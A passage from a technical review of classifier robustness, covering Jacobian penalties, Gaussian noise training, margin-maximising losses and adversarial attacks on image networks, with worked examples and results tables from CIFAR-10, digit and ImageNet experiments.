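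Alignment also gives a reason to train with a Jacobian penalty or small input noise. The part of the Jacobian orthogonal to x has no effect on Jx, so the loss at x provides no gradient to remove it. Small random noise moves the input off x, so that part then affects the output and the loss. A Jacobian penalty shrinks it directly.

*GrokAlign* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduced a Jacobian penalty of the same name and tested it partly on random noise. The training set had 400 examples with 40,000 coordinates each, and only the first two coordinates determined the label. With weight decay alone, the network first became accurate on new data and only later tolerant of Gaussian noise in the irrelevant coordinates. With the Jacobian penalty, this tolerance appeared much sooner.

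They also trained convolutional networks on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images and attacked them with worst-case perturbations of up to 4/255 per coordinate. Robustness improved with the Jacobian penalty but declined as training continued with weight decay alone. The penalty made the Jacobians both smaller in norm and more aligned with the training images, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of alignment.

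Later work by Walker and colleagues mainly measured how long networks take to generalise after fitting their training data, a delay known as grokking. On handwritten digits with cross-entropy, GrokAlign reduced the average time from 2,070 epochs to 329. In a separate test on tabular data, they changed the starting point of a kernel method to encourage alignment. The share of correctly classified test points that an attack could flip fell from 71.6% to 68.3%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 84.9% to 83.2%.

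### Deeper networks and random noise

Lyu and Li's convergence theorem covers homogeneous networks of any depth, but the proofs that the resulting networks are fragile cover only two layers. Vardi and colleagues leave deeper networks and other optimisation methods as open problems. These proofs also assume nearly orthogonal data, unlike photographs, whose classes overlap and whose neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. The first-order conditions hold only in the limit of infinite training, so a network stopped after an ordinary number of steps may be some way from satisfying them.

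The theorems cover random noise much less fully than worst-case perturbations. Frei and colleagues prove accuracy for Gaussian scatter at the level in the training data, but they give no error rate for a trained network at higher noise levels. That rate cannot be determined from the length of the shortest perturbation that causes an error.

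## Experiments that penalise the Jacobian or train on noise

In theory, a network with smaller derivatives should tolerate more noise. Controlled experiments test this by training the same network on the same data with and without a Jacobian penalty, or with and without noise on the inputs. In these experiments, a moderate penalty reduces accuracy on clean inputs only slightly and makes the shortest perturbation that an attack finds about two to three times longer. Training on the noise itself gives the largest measured gains in robustness to random noise.

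Shrinking all the scores by the same factor also shrinks the Jacobian without changing any decision, so a smaller Jacobian alone is not evidence of robustness. The linearised margin, the accuracy on perturbed inputs and the length of the shortest perturbation an attack finds are better evidence, because rescaling cannot change them.

Adversarial attacks give only an upper bound on the input margin. Most of them follow the gradient, so they can miss a harmful perturbation if the network is flat at the test inputs but steep a short distance away. Tests with random noise avoid this problem because they don't search for a perturbation.

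### From a bound on the margin to a penalty

Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, derived a Jacobian penalty from a lower bound on the input margin. It is a version of the earlier Lipschitz bound: a constant times the lead of the correct class, divided by the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian at any point no farther from the input than the boundary is. (The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector.)

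The constant in the published theorem is too large by a factor of two, because the proof should use a vector of length 1 but uses one of length 2. For example, the two scores x and −x give a lead of 2 at x = 1 and a Jacobian with spectral norm √2. The boundary is at a distance of 1, but the published formula guarantees a distance of at least 2. The correct bound is the lead divided by the product of √2 and the spectral norm, which is 1 in this example.

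The looser bound, which multiplies the norms of the layers' weight matrices, depends heavily on the choice of norm. For four square layers of 784 units with orthonormal rows, the product of the spectral norms is 1, while the product of the Frobenius norms is about 615,000. This is one reason to penalise the Jacobian itself. Sokolić and colleagues penalise its average squared Frobenius norm at the training points, because the gradient of the spectral norm takes a lot of computation.

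They were mainly interested in the gap between training and test error, which their theory bounds in terms of the input margin, and they did not test noise or attacks. Their penalty uses the Jacobian of the probabilities, which a softmax computes from the network's scores, so a network can reduce the penalty by becoming more confident, as it can with a penalty on the loss gradient.

Suppose one of two classes scores 1 higher than the other and the gradient of this difference with respect to the input has norm 2, so the linearised margin is 0.5. Multiplying both scores by ten does not move the decision boundary, but it reduces the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian after the softmax from 0.56 to 0.0013, because the probabilities hardly change near such a confident prediction. A linearised margin computed from the probabilities rises from 0.59 to about 550. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial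 Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (Jakubovitz and Giryes, 2018) avoids this by penalising the Jacobian of the scores before the softmax.

The size of the Jacobian can also differ between training and test inputs. Sokolić and colleagues trained fully connected networks of two to five layers on 5,000 handwritten digits, with normalised weights and no Jacobian penalty. As depth increased, the Jacobian's largest spectral norm fell on the training images but rose on the test images. A penalty applied only at training points may therefore leave the Jacobian large at new inputs. The softmax may explain part of the difference, since its output changes little where the network is confident, and networks are usually most confident on their training data.

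### Estimating the norm with random projections

Backpropagation computes the gradient of one number at a time, so the exact Frobenius norm of the Jacobian needs one backward pass per class. For a small network and ten classes, this increased the time per training batch tenfold in Sokolić and colleagues' implementation. For larger networks, they used a penalty that is faster to compute. At each layer, it penalises the gradient of one randomly chosen output with respect to that layer's input. This added 58% to the training time on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, but the penalty doesn't directly measure sensitivity to the network's input.

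Judy Hoffman, Daniel Roberts and Sho Yaida avoid most of the cost in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* by estimating the norm from random combinations of the scores. For C classes,

‖J‖²_F = C × the average of ‖vJ‖²,

where v is a random direction of length 1 in the C-dimensional space of scores. The estimate for one input takes four steps:

1. Draw C independent standard normal numbers and divide them by their joint length to obtain v.
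2. Compute the weighted sum of the scores, v·f(x), which is a single number.
3. Run one backward pass to obtain the gradient of this number with respect to x, which is vJ.
4. Square the length of this gradient and multiply by C.

The method works because the squared components of v average 1/C each, and the products of different components average zero. The average of ‖vJ‖² is therefore the sum of the squared row norms of J, divided by C. Training adds λ/2 times the average estimate over a batch to the loss. (One of the printed formulas omits the factor C, though the accompanying algorithm includes it. Without this factor, the penalty would be ten times too weak for ten classes.)

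A single draw can be far from the true value. For the earlier network with score gradients (10, 0) and (10, 1), the squared norm is 201, but one draw can give anything from about 1 to 401. Hoffman and colleagues prove that the variance of one draw is at most 2(C − 1)/(C + 2) times the square of the true value. The standard deviation is therefore at most 122% of the true value for ten classes, and below 142% for any number. If the errors are independent and the norms similar, averaging over a batch of 100 images reduces the ten-class bound from 122% to about 12%.

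The estimate was accurate enough in practice. On handwritten digits with λ = 0.01, training with one projection, three projections or the exact norm gave nearly identical test accuracies and Jacobian norms. With one projection, training took about 1.3 times as long as without a penalty. The largest slowdown was about twofold, for an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10.

### What the penalty costs on clean data

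A strong penalty can greatly reduce training accuracy and still improve accuracy on clean test images. Sokolić and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on reduced ImageNet images with their layer-by-layer penalty, at a strength of 1. Without data augmentation, the penalty lowered training accuracy from 89.8% to 59.5% but raised test accuracy from 28.3% to 35.7%. With random crops and colour changes, training accuracy was 59.9% even without the penalty, and adding the penalty raised test accuracy only from 46.8% to 47.5%.

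The benefit was also largest with little data. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the penalty on the full Jacobian raised clean accuracy from 60.9% to 66.2% with 2,500 training images and from 87.4% to 89.0% with 50,000. On 1,000 handwritten digits, a network with the Jacobian penalty reached 96.0%, compared with 94.0% with weight decay.

Hoffman and colleagues found no such advantage over weight decay. With ten training digits per class, accuracy was 84.5% with the Jacobian penalty and 84.3% with weight decay. With thirty, it was 91.3% and 91.2%. They penalised the Jacobian of the scores rather than of the probabilities and used a different network and training schedule, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear.

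The next table gives their results with the full training sets and λ = 0.01. The digit network has two convolutional layers and the CIFAR-10 network has four, and both have three fully connected layers. Dropout randomly switches off units during training.

| Training method | Clean accuracy, digits | Jacobian norm, digits | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Jacobian norm, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
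| No regularisation | 98.9% | 32.9 | 76.8% | 115.1 |
| Weight decay | 99.2% | 4.6 | 77.8% | 29.4 |
| Dropout | 98.6% | 21.5 | 80.7% | 184.2 |
| Jacobian penalty | 99.0% | 1.1 | 75.4% | 4.0 |
| All three | 99.1% | 1.2 | 78.6% | 5.2 |

The penalty alone reduces the Jacobian norm about thirtyfold on both data sets. It has no clear effect on clean accuracy for the digits and lowers it by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10, where Hoffman and colleagues did not retune λ. Dropout gives the highest clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and also the largest Jacobian norm, so high clean accuracy does not require a small one. Hoffman and colleagues interpret the smaller norms as larger margins. But they do not report the output margins, so the norms may have fallen only because the scores shrank.

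### How far attacks have to go

Jakubovitz and Giryes measured distances to the boundary with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the boundary as linear and moves the input to it until the predicted class changes. Their measure of robustness is the length of the perturbation divided by the length of the image vector, averaged over images. Rescaling the scores does not affect this measure, because the length of each DeepFool step is a linearised margin.

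They first trained each network normally, then continued training with a penalty of λ times the square root of the sum of the squared Jacobian entries. Their λ is therefore not comparable with that of Hoffman and colleagues. The digit network has two convolutional layers, and the network for CIFAR-10 and its 100-class version, CIFAR-100, has eight. Both networks also have two fully connected layers.

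| Data | λ | Clean accuracy without penalty | Clean accuracy with penalty | DeepFool distance without penalty | DeepFool distance with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.1 | 99.08% | 98.44% | 0.207 | 0.342 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 88.79% | 89.16% | 0.0121 | 0.0342 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.02 | 59.64% | 59.20% | 0.0061 | 0.0155 |

The distances increased by factors of 1.7 to 2.8, while clean accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points. Rescaling does not affect these distances, so their increase is evidence that the linearised margin grew.

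The scores probably shrank too. On the digits, the average Jacobian norm fell by a factor of 4.4, from 0.140 to 0.032, while the DeepFool distance grew only by a factor of 1.7. If the distance is roughly proportional to the output margin divided by the Jacobian norm, the output margins must have fallen by a factor of about 2.7. Most of the drop in the norm would then come from smaller scores rather than a more distant boundary.

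Increasing λ increases the distance only up to a point. On the digits, the distance stayed near 0.34 from λ = 0.1 to λ = 1, while clean accuracy fell to 95.2%. On CIFAR-10, raising λ from 2 to 5 reduced the distance from 0.048 to 0.046 and clean accuracy from 86.3% to 81.5%. This resembles the earlier calculation for the hinge loss, in which too strong a penalty leaves points underfitted.

These trade-offs also complicate comparisons between penalties. On the digits, Jakubovitz and Giryes found that the Jacobian penalty gave a longer distance (0.342) than the Cross-Lipschitz penalty on score differences (0.300, also applied after normal training). At similar clean accuracy, however, the Cross-Lipschitz penalty did slightly better. Its network had a clean accuracy of 98.91%, while weaker Jacobian penalties gave distances of 0.263 at 98.97% and 0.289 at 98.76%. On CIFAR-10 the Jacobian penalty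 did better on both distance and accuracy, but only one Cross-Lipschitz result is available.

Penalising the derivatives of an earlier layer was less effective. On the digits, the distance fell from 0.342 to 0.282 when the penalty applied to the outputs of the second-to-last layer, and to 0.232 one layer earlier. Jakubovitz and Giryes explain that the weights of the later layers, which such a penalty does not cover, can compensate for it.

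### Were the attacks strong enough?

DeepFool relies on the same linear approximation that motivates the penalty. Jakubovitz and Giryes also used a single-step attack and an attack that changes one pixel at a time. On the digits, the pixel-by-pixel attack did more damage to the network with the Jacobian penalty than to one with a penalty on the gradient of the loss. They point out that a change of size A in each of n pixels has Euclidean length √n·|A|. A network can therefore have a large Euclidean margin and still be vulnerable to large changes in a few pixels.

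Hoffman and colleagues used stronger attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps up the loss while keeping the change to each pixel within a fixed limit. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the shortest perturbation that changes the prediction. On the digits, networks with the Jacobian penalty withstood both attacks better than those without it. Hoffman and colleagues write that a suitable λ can typically double the distance to a misclassification with little loss of clean accuracy. That gain is far smaller than the thirtyfold reduction in the Jacobian norm, but the baselines differ because the networks in the distance tests already used weight decay and, in most cases, dropout.

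The penalty alone also did better than adversarial training on the digits, but the comparison was uneven because the adversarial training used single-step perturbations of at most 0.01 per pixel, while the PGD test allowed up to 32/255, or about 0.125. Jakubovitz and Giryes also compared the penalty with a weak baseline. Making 10% of each training batch adversarial increased the DeepFool distance on the digits from 0.207 to 0.237, but making 50% adversarial reduced it to 0.187. These experiments do not show that a Jacobian penalty is better than well-tuned adversarial training, but the two can complement each other. On CIFAR-10, Jakubovitz and Giryes measured a distance of 0.060 with both, 0.034 with the penalty alone and 0.012 with adversarial training alone.

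Some of the attacks failed to find the nearest error. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack failed on some images, even with no fixed limit on the perturbation. A long enough perturbation can turn any image into one of another class, so these failures indicate a poor search. Hoffman and colleagues had not tuned the attack for this network. They also found that PGD often needed longer perturbations than the Carlini–Wagner attack, and warn that simple attacks can be misleading about where the boundary lies. They suggest the penalty may simplify the loss surface that attacks search. Agreement between several well-tuned attacks would be stronger evidence than any of these curves alone.

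### An explicit penalty compared with added noise

Hoffman and colleagues tested random noise by adding independent Gaussian noise to every pixel and clipping the result to the valid range. On the digits, the Jacobian penalty preserved accuracy better than weight decay or dropout. But they had chosen λ partly for its performance on this kind of noise, while they used standard settings for weight decay and dropout. The advantage also appeared on CIFAR-10 with the same λ, which makes tuning a less likely explanation.

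On ImageNet, a Jacobian penalty with λ between 0.0001 and 0.001 made ResNet-18 more robust to attacks but gave no visible improvement under random noise. Hoffman and colleagues ran each setting only once. They suggest that the network may already tolerate random noise well without the penalty.

Camuto and colleagues compared training on noise with an explicit penalty, using networks with two hidden layers of 512 units on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They trained one version without noise, one with noise of variance 0.1 on the input, one with the same noise on the input and every hidden layer, and one with the penalty derived from noise at all layers. As the noise on the test images increased, accuracy fell most slowly for the network with noise at all layers and the network with the penalty.

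The penalty in this comparison includes the derivatives with respect to every hidden layer. The experiment therefore supports the derivation of the penalty, but it does not compare input noise with a penalty on the input Jacobian alone. In other experiments on SVHN, the test loss changed during training in nearly the same way with the penalty as with the noise. This extends the earlier evidence, from the start of training, that the penalty accounts for most of the noise's effect.

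For classification, Camuto and colleagues simplify the penalty by leaving out the products of different classes' gradients. Leaving them out can matter when the classes' scores rise and fall together. For score gradients of (10, 0) and (10, 1) and equal class probabilities, the full trace Tr(JᵀHJ) is 0.25, while the simplified penalty is 50.25. In their trained networks the omitted products were generally small, but they were larger for derivatives with respect to the input, which determine the effect of input noise.

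Camuto and colleagues infer larger input margins from smaller Jacobians without reporting the output margins. Their measurements show that noise and the penalty made predictions less confident, so some of the reduction in the Jacobian probably came from smaller scores. But smaller scores alone cannot explain the improved accuracy on noisy images, so the decision boundaries must have changed as well. They did not test worst-case perturbations.

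### Noise combined with a loss that separates features

Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues (2025), in *Training More Robust Classification Model via Discriminative Loss and Gaussian Noise Injection*, try to make classifiers more tolerant of noise without reducing their accuracy on clean inputs. They add a loss on the features, which are the outputs of the layer just before the scores. The boundaries between classes are planes in feature space, so distances to them can be computed exactly.

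The loss has three main parts. The first penalises any clean image whose features are farther than δᵥ from the centre of its class. The second is a hinge loss on distance instead of score, which is zero once each class centre is at least δ_d from the nearest boundary. The third pulls the features of noisy images to within δᵥ of their class centre. If the first two parts are zero, every clean training image is at least δ_d − δᵥ from the nearest boundary in feature space.

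Using both parts of the loss that are computed on clean images prevents the network from increasing the margin by rescaling one layer relative to the next. Doubling all the features doubles the distances to the boundaries, but it also doubles the spread of each class, which the loss penalises. The resulting margin is still a distance in feature space, and only the part of the loss computed on noisy images relates it to perturbations of the input.

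Nguyen and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with five methods. All except normal training used Gaussian noise with σ = 0.06, or about 15/255. Stability training pulls the features of each noisy image towards those of its clean original.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at σ = 8/255 | Accuracy at σ = 16/255 | Accuracy at σ = 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 92.7% | 87.7% | 64.9% | 50.3% |
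| Noisy images only | 89.6% | 90.0% | 89.8% | 87.9% |
| Clean and noisy images | 91.5% | 91.2% | 90.1% | 89.0% |
| Stability training | 91.1% | 91.3% | 89.1% | 84.6% |
| Noise with feature loss | 92.7% | 92.6% | 91.2% | 89.4% |

Nearly all the gain under noise comes from training on noisy images. At σ = 16/255, training on noisy images as well as clean ones raises accuracy by 25.1 points, and the feature loss adds another 1.1. The feature loss is more useful on clean images, where it recovers the 1.2 points lost by training on noise. The network trained only on noisy images is slightly more accurate on mildly noisy images than on clean ones, so it has partly adapted to the noise itself.

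The pattern was similar on SVHN with training noise of σ = 0.15. At a test noise of σ = 36/255, accuracy was 66.4% with normal training, 91.6% with training on clean and noisy images, and 92.5% with the feature loss. On clean test images, accuracy was 95.7%, 95.3% and 96.1%, respectively.

On a smaller set of road photographs, training on clean and noisy images raised accuracy at σ = 40/255 from 59.3% to 95.4%, and the feature loss brought it to 95.5%. Clean accuracy was 96.8% with normal training and 97.4% with the feature loss, a difference of two images in a test set of about 380. The reported spreads measure variation across repeated tests with new noise, and no spreads are given for the clean accuracies. The small differences between the noise-trained networks are therefore much less certain than the large gap between them and the normally trained ones.

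These accuracies directly measure tolerance to random noise, and rescaling the scores does not change them. They do not show how far an input is from the nearest decision boundary.

### Noise and the curvature of the loss

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that a network whose features are stable under Gaussian noise has low curvature in its cross-entropy loss. Let η be the probability that noise moves the features by no more than δ. Let W be the largest norm of any class's weight vector in the last layer, and suppose that all scores lie between −K and K. If λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian with respect to the input, then

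Σλᵢ² ≤ (8/σ⁴) (ηW²δ² + 4(1 − η)K²).

One can derive this from the variance of the loss under noise. If the features move by at most δ, the loss changes by at most 2Wδ. Otherwise it changes by at most 4K, because of the limit on the scores. In a second-order expansion, the variance of the loss is

σ²‖∇ℓ‖² + ½σ⁴Σλᵢ²,

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. If the loss changes little, both terms must be small. Stable features therefore imply a small loss gradient as well as low curvature, which connects this result to the gradient penalties derived from noise.

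The bound is loose for realistic noise. At σ = 0.06, the factor 8/σ⁴ is about 617,000. If 1% of noisy copies move the features by more than δ and K is 10, the second term alone allows Σλᵢ² to reach about 2.5 million. The theorem also assumes that the second-order expansion holds across the whole range of the noise, which is doubtful for a ReLU network.

Low curvature of the loss also does not imply a distant or flat decision boundary. For a linear score with an output margin of 1 and a gradient of norm 2, the largest curvature of the cross-entropy loss is 0.79. Multiplying the score by ten reduces this curvature to 0.018, but the boundary was already flat and does not move. Testing whether noise training flattens the boundary would require measuring the curvature of the score differences or of the boundary itself.

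## Experiments that enlarge the input margin directly

A network can reduce a Jacobian penalty just by shrinking its scores. Several training methods avoid this by including an estimate of the distance to the boundary in the loss. The resulting networks withstand worst-case perturbations better than normally trained ones. However, some of the reported gains disappear under stronger attacks, and the remaining gains usually come with lower accuracy on clean inputs.

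### A hinge on the linearised margin

Elsayed and colleagues replace the output margin in the hinge loss with a distance. For an input x of class y and a rival class j, their loss is

max(0, γ − (f_y(x) − fⱼ(x)) / ‖∇f_y(x) − ∇fⱼ(x)‖),

where γ is a target distance and the norm is the dual of the one that measures distance. The loss for the input is either the sum of these terms over the rival classes or the largest of them. A correctly classified point pays for the amount by which its linearised margin falls short of γ, and pays nothing beyond γ. A misclassified point pays γ plus its estimated distance from the correct side.

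The earlier example point, with output margin 0.5 and a gradient of norm 2, has a linearised margin of 0.25. At γ = 0.3 its loss is 0.05, and rescaling the scores does not change this. At γ = 0.2 its loss is zero, so the point does not affect the weight updates. A Jacobian penalty would keep flattening the network at this point however far it was from the boundary. At a misclassified point, a steeper gradient shortens the estimated distance to the correct side, which lowers the margin loss but raises the Jacobian penalty.

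The exact gradient of this loss with respect to the weights involves second derivatives, which take a lot of memory to compute. Elsayed and colleagues therefore treat the denominator as a constant when they update the weights, and recompute it at the next step. This approximation hardly changed the accuracy on handwritten digits. Training took 20% to 60% longer than with cross-entropy.

Because the shortcut holds the denominator constant, scaling up the scores appears to increase the distance, so the updates push the scores up. The recomputed denominator then grows by the same factor, and the loss returns to its earlier value. Each update is in effect that of an output-margin loss in which a point has weight 1/‖∇m‖, and the distance only determines when the loss becomes zero.

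In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the hinge loss may rarely have reached zero, and so may have rewarded extra distance at almost every point. The target distances were between 5,000 and 20,000, while the average estimated distance for test images was about 100 at the input layer, compared with about 70 for a network trained with cross-entropy. The same target also applied to several hidden layers, where distances have a different scale.

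The margin-trained networks, which also had a small cross-entropy term in their loss, kept their accuracy on clean images. On ImageNet, they and the cross-entropy networks both reached 78%. Under a single-step attack that changed each pixel by up to 0.1, ImageNet accuracy was 44% with the margin loss and 33% without it. On the digits, with perturbations of the same size computed on a separate network, the best margin-trained network scored 90% and the cross-entropy network 67%. Networks with a margin at every layer did better than those with a margin only at the input, even though the attacks changed only the input. Margin training also helped when labels were wrong. With 80% of the digit labels randomised, accuracy on clean test images was 96.4% with the Euclidean margin loss and 93.9% with cross-entropy.

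### Training at the nearest boundary point

A linearised margin uses the gradient at the training point, which may differ from the gradient at the boundary. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, work at the boundary instead. Their method, Max-Margin Adversarial training, looks for the shortest successful perturbation δ*, the smallest change to the input that changes the prediction. Its length d is the input margin. The objective is

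Σ max(0, d_max − dᵢ) over correctly classified points + β Σ ordinary loss over misclassified points.

Misclassified points have their own term because their margin is not well defined, as Guo and Zhang (2021) note in their survey *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning*. Training has to classify such a point correctly before its distance to the decision boundary counts.

Differentiating d looks difficult, because d is itself the solution of a search. But a small change in the weights moves the boundary near x + δ* by the resulting change in output margin there, divided by the norm of the gradient there. For the Euclidean distance,

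∂d/∂θ = (1/‖∇m(x + δ*)‖) × ∂m(x + δ*)/∂θ,

where θ stands for the network's weights. Raising the output margin at the nearest boundary point therefore increases the input margin at x.

The earlier score x² − 1 shows how the formula differs from the linearised margin. The score is a(x² − c) with a = c = 1, and the positive point x = 2 has its nearest boundary point at x = 1. Lowering c by a small amount moves the boundary away from x = 2 by half that amount. The formula gives this exactly, because it uses the slope at the boundary, which is 2. The linearised margin uses the slope at x = 2, which is 4, and so gives only a quarter of the change in c. Raising a does not move the boundary, and the formula correctly gives zero because the score at the boundary is zero for every a. The shortcut of Elsayed and colleagues gives a rate of 3/4 for the same change in a.

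In practice, one training step works as follows:

1. An attack looks for a perturbation that changes the prediction, and a line search along it finds where the change happens.
2. If the perturbation is shorter than d_max, training lowers the cross-entropy at that boundary point.
3. If the clean input is already misclassified, training lowers its ordinary loss.

Cross-entropy replaces the output margin because it is smooth and involves all the rival classes. The attack may fail to find the shortest perturbation, and the method then works on a boundary point farther away than the nearest one.

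Each point thus has its own perturbation size, while standard adversarial training uses one ε for all. Suppose ε = 0.05, and two points lie 0.02 and 0.10 from the boundary. The worst perturbation of the farther point stops short of the boundary, at some positive output margin k. Training that raises the smallest output margin within 0.05 of this point also raises the distance at which the margin first falls to k, which is a lower bound on the input margin. The worst perturbation of the nearer point crosses the boundary and ends at a negative output margin. The distance to that level is only an upper bound on the input margin, so training can raise it without raising the input margin. Ding and colleagues use this argument to explain why a fixed ε can be too large for points near the boundary. They test robustness on the digits and CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited in Euclidean length or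 per coordinate.

### Raising a guaranteed lower bound

*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues, 2023) uses the guaranteed lower bound introduced at the start, the smallest value of (f_y − fⱼ)/Lⱼ over the rival classes, instead of the estimated distance. It replaces the minimum with a smooth version that depends on every rival class and never exceeds the true minimum. The training loss is cross-entropy plus, for correctly classified points only, a term that falls as this smooth bound grows.

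The method depends on good limits for the Lipschitz constants. Multiplying the norms of the layers ignores the fact that a ReLU never decreases. Fazlyab and colleagues use this fact by splitting each ReLU into a linear half and a remainder, max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2. The linear halves of neighbouring layers can then combine before any norm is taken. For one hidden layer with weight matrices W and G, the limit falls from ‖G‖‖W‖ to

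½‖GW‖ + ½‖G‖‖W‖.

The function |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) has two weight matrices, each with norm √2, so the product of their norms is 2. But GW = 1 − 1 = 0, and the improved limit is 1, which is exact.

They also bound the difference of each pair of scores directly instead of deriving the bound from a single constant for the whole network. On the digit network, the average limit was 2,760 with the product of norms and a single constant. The improved method reduced it to 420 with a single constant and to 64 when applied to each pair. The last limit is 43 times smaller than the first, so the guaranteed distance is 43 times larger for the same scores.

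The next table compares the resulting networks with normally trained ones and with the best earlier method of this kind on networks of similar size. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that are correctly classified and have a guaranteed distance above ε. Distances are Euclidean.

| Data and ε | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1.58 | Normal | 99.0% | 45.4% | 0% |
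| Digits, 1.58 | Best earlier method | 96.3% | 78.2% | 55.8% |
| Digits, 1.58 | Fazlyab and colleagues | 96.3% | 88.0% | 63.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | Normal | 87.5% | 32.5% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | Best earlier method | 77.4% | 70.4% | 60.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | Fazlyab and colleagues | 74.8% | 72.3% | 64.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 36/255 | Normal | 35.9% | 19.4% | 0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 36/255 | Best earlier method | 36.9% | 33.3% | 23.4% |
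| Tiny ImageNet, 36/255 | Fazlyab and colleagues | 24.0% | 23.0% | 18.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the certificates and the attack together show that between 64.2% and 72.3% of test images are correctly classified and have an input margin above 36/255. For the normally trained network, the share is at most 32.5%. The margins therefore grew, even if the attack was weak, but clean accuracy fell by 12.7 percentage points. On Tiny ImageNet, which has small photographs in 200 classes, the method did worse than several earlier ones on every measure. Fazlyab and colleagues say that the number of classes is a difficulty, since each pair needs its own constant, and that a constant for the whole input space is still conservative.

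### Taking the methods apart

Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, asked which parts of a margin method produce the robustness. At one end they put the hinge of Elsayed and colleagues, applied at the input only and to the strongest rival class only. At the other end they put Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), which Yuancheng Xu, Yanchao Sun and others introduced in 2023. DyART differs from the simple hinge in five ways:

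- Training starts with a burn-in, a period of ordinary cross-entropy training.
- The margin loss is (1/α)e^(−αd) for distances d below γ and zero above, and it skips misclassified points.
- An attack called FAB, which linearises the boundary repeatedly, measures the distance.
- A smooth "soft boundary" replaces the exact one, so that FAB does not have to treat each rival class separately.
- The weight updates use a formula for the gradient of the distance, similar to that of Max-Margin Adversarial training, instead of a constant denominator.

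Brooks and colleagues trained VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and ran two tests on it with changes of up to 8/255 per coordinate. The first, APGD-CE, is an improved version of PGD that tries to increase the cross-entropy loss. The second, AutoAttack, combines APGD-CE with three other attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if all four fail. For each method, the table shows the version that did best under APGD-CE. The coefficient λ multiplies the margin loss.

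| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under APGD-CE | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 89.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Linearised-margin hinge | 87.4% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Hinge with burn-in | 86.4% | 27.6% | 0% |
| Burn-in and exponential loss, λ = 25 | 85.2% | 26.8% | 0% |
| Burn-in and exponential loss, λ = 1,000 | 83.6% | 49.3% | 0.1% |
| Hinge with FAB distance | 85.2% | 5.4% | 0% |
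| Hinge with FAB and soft boundary | 85.3% | 25.7% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.8% | 33.5% | 33.2% |

Only DyART is robust at this radius. For the other networks, AutoAttack found a damaging perturbation of at most 8/255 for practically every image, so almost none of their input margins exceeded 8/255. APGD-CE alone often failed to find such a perturbation, as the networks' scores under that attack show. Their margins may still have grown, but a test at a single radius cannot detect growth below that radius.

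The constant denominator could explain why APGD-CE failed. It pushes the scores up, which can shrink the gradient of cross-entropy until it is too small to guide the attack. Another attack in AutoAttack uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. Brooks and colleagues do not report the size of the scores, so this explanation is a conjecture.

They conclude that burn-in and a heavier penalty on small margins both help, that an accurate gradient of the distance helps greatly, and that measuring the distance more accurately does not help. The evidence for burn-in and the heavier penalty comes from APGD-CE alone. At the settings they list for DyART (α = 3 and γ = 16/255), the exponential loss hardly favours small margins, since a point on the boundary has only 1.2 times the weight of a point at the target distance. If the added loss used the same α, the rise from 26.8% to 49.3%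 came from making λ forty times larger, and a plain hinge with λ = 1,000 might have done as well. Fazlyab and colleagues tried a strictly convex penalty to give small margins more weight and measured no significant improvement.

The conclusion about the gradient fits the theory behind Max-Margin Adversarial training and the AutoAttack results. But no network in the comparison combined the constant denominator with all the other parts of DyART, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the gradient either. DyART gained robustness but lost 16.4 points of clean accuracy. Brooks and colleagues left out the ten million synthetic training images and the weight averaging used in the original version, both of which might have reduced this loss.

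### A case where accuracy and robustness conflict

Researchers have disputed whether such a loss is avoidable since 2018, when Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed data on which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust (*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*). The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. Each of the other D features is normal with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

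With D = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of the weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01. A classifier that takes the sign of this average is right 99.9% of the time. An adversary who can change each feature by 0.06 can shift the average from 0.03y to −0.03y, which makes the classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the first feature is right 95% of the time and withstands any change of less than 1 per feature.

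No classifier can avoid this conflict. After the adversary has shifted its weak features, a positive input whose first feature is correct has the same distribution as an untouched negative input whose first feature is misleading. A classifier that labels these negative inputs correctly must therefore mislabel the shifted positive ones. Inputs with a correct first feature are 19 times as common as inputs with a misleading one, so each percentage point of clean error allows at most 19 points of accuracy under attack. In general, a clean accuracy of 1 − δ limits the accuracy under attack to δp/(1 − p). At 99% clean accuracy the limit is 19%, and at 96% it is 76%. More training data would not raise the limit, because it follows from the distribution of the inputs and labels.

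A second theorem shows that if η is at least 4/√D and p is at most 0.975, the linear classifier with weights of norm 1 that minimises the expected hinge loss has clean accuracy above 99% and accuracy under attack below 1%. Minimising the worst-case hinge loss instead gives a classifier whose clean accuracy and accuracy under attack are both p.

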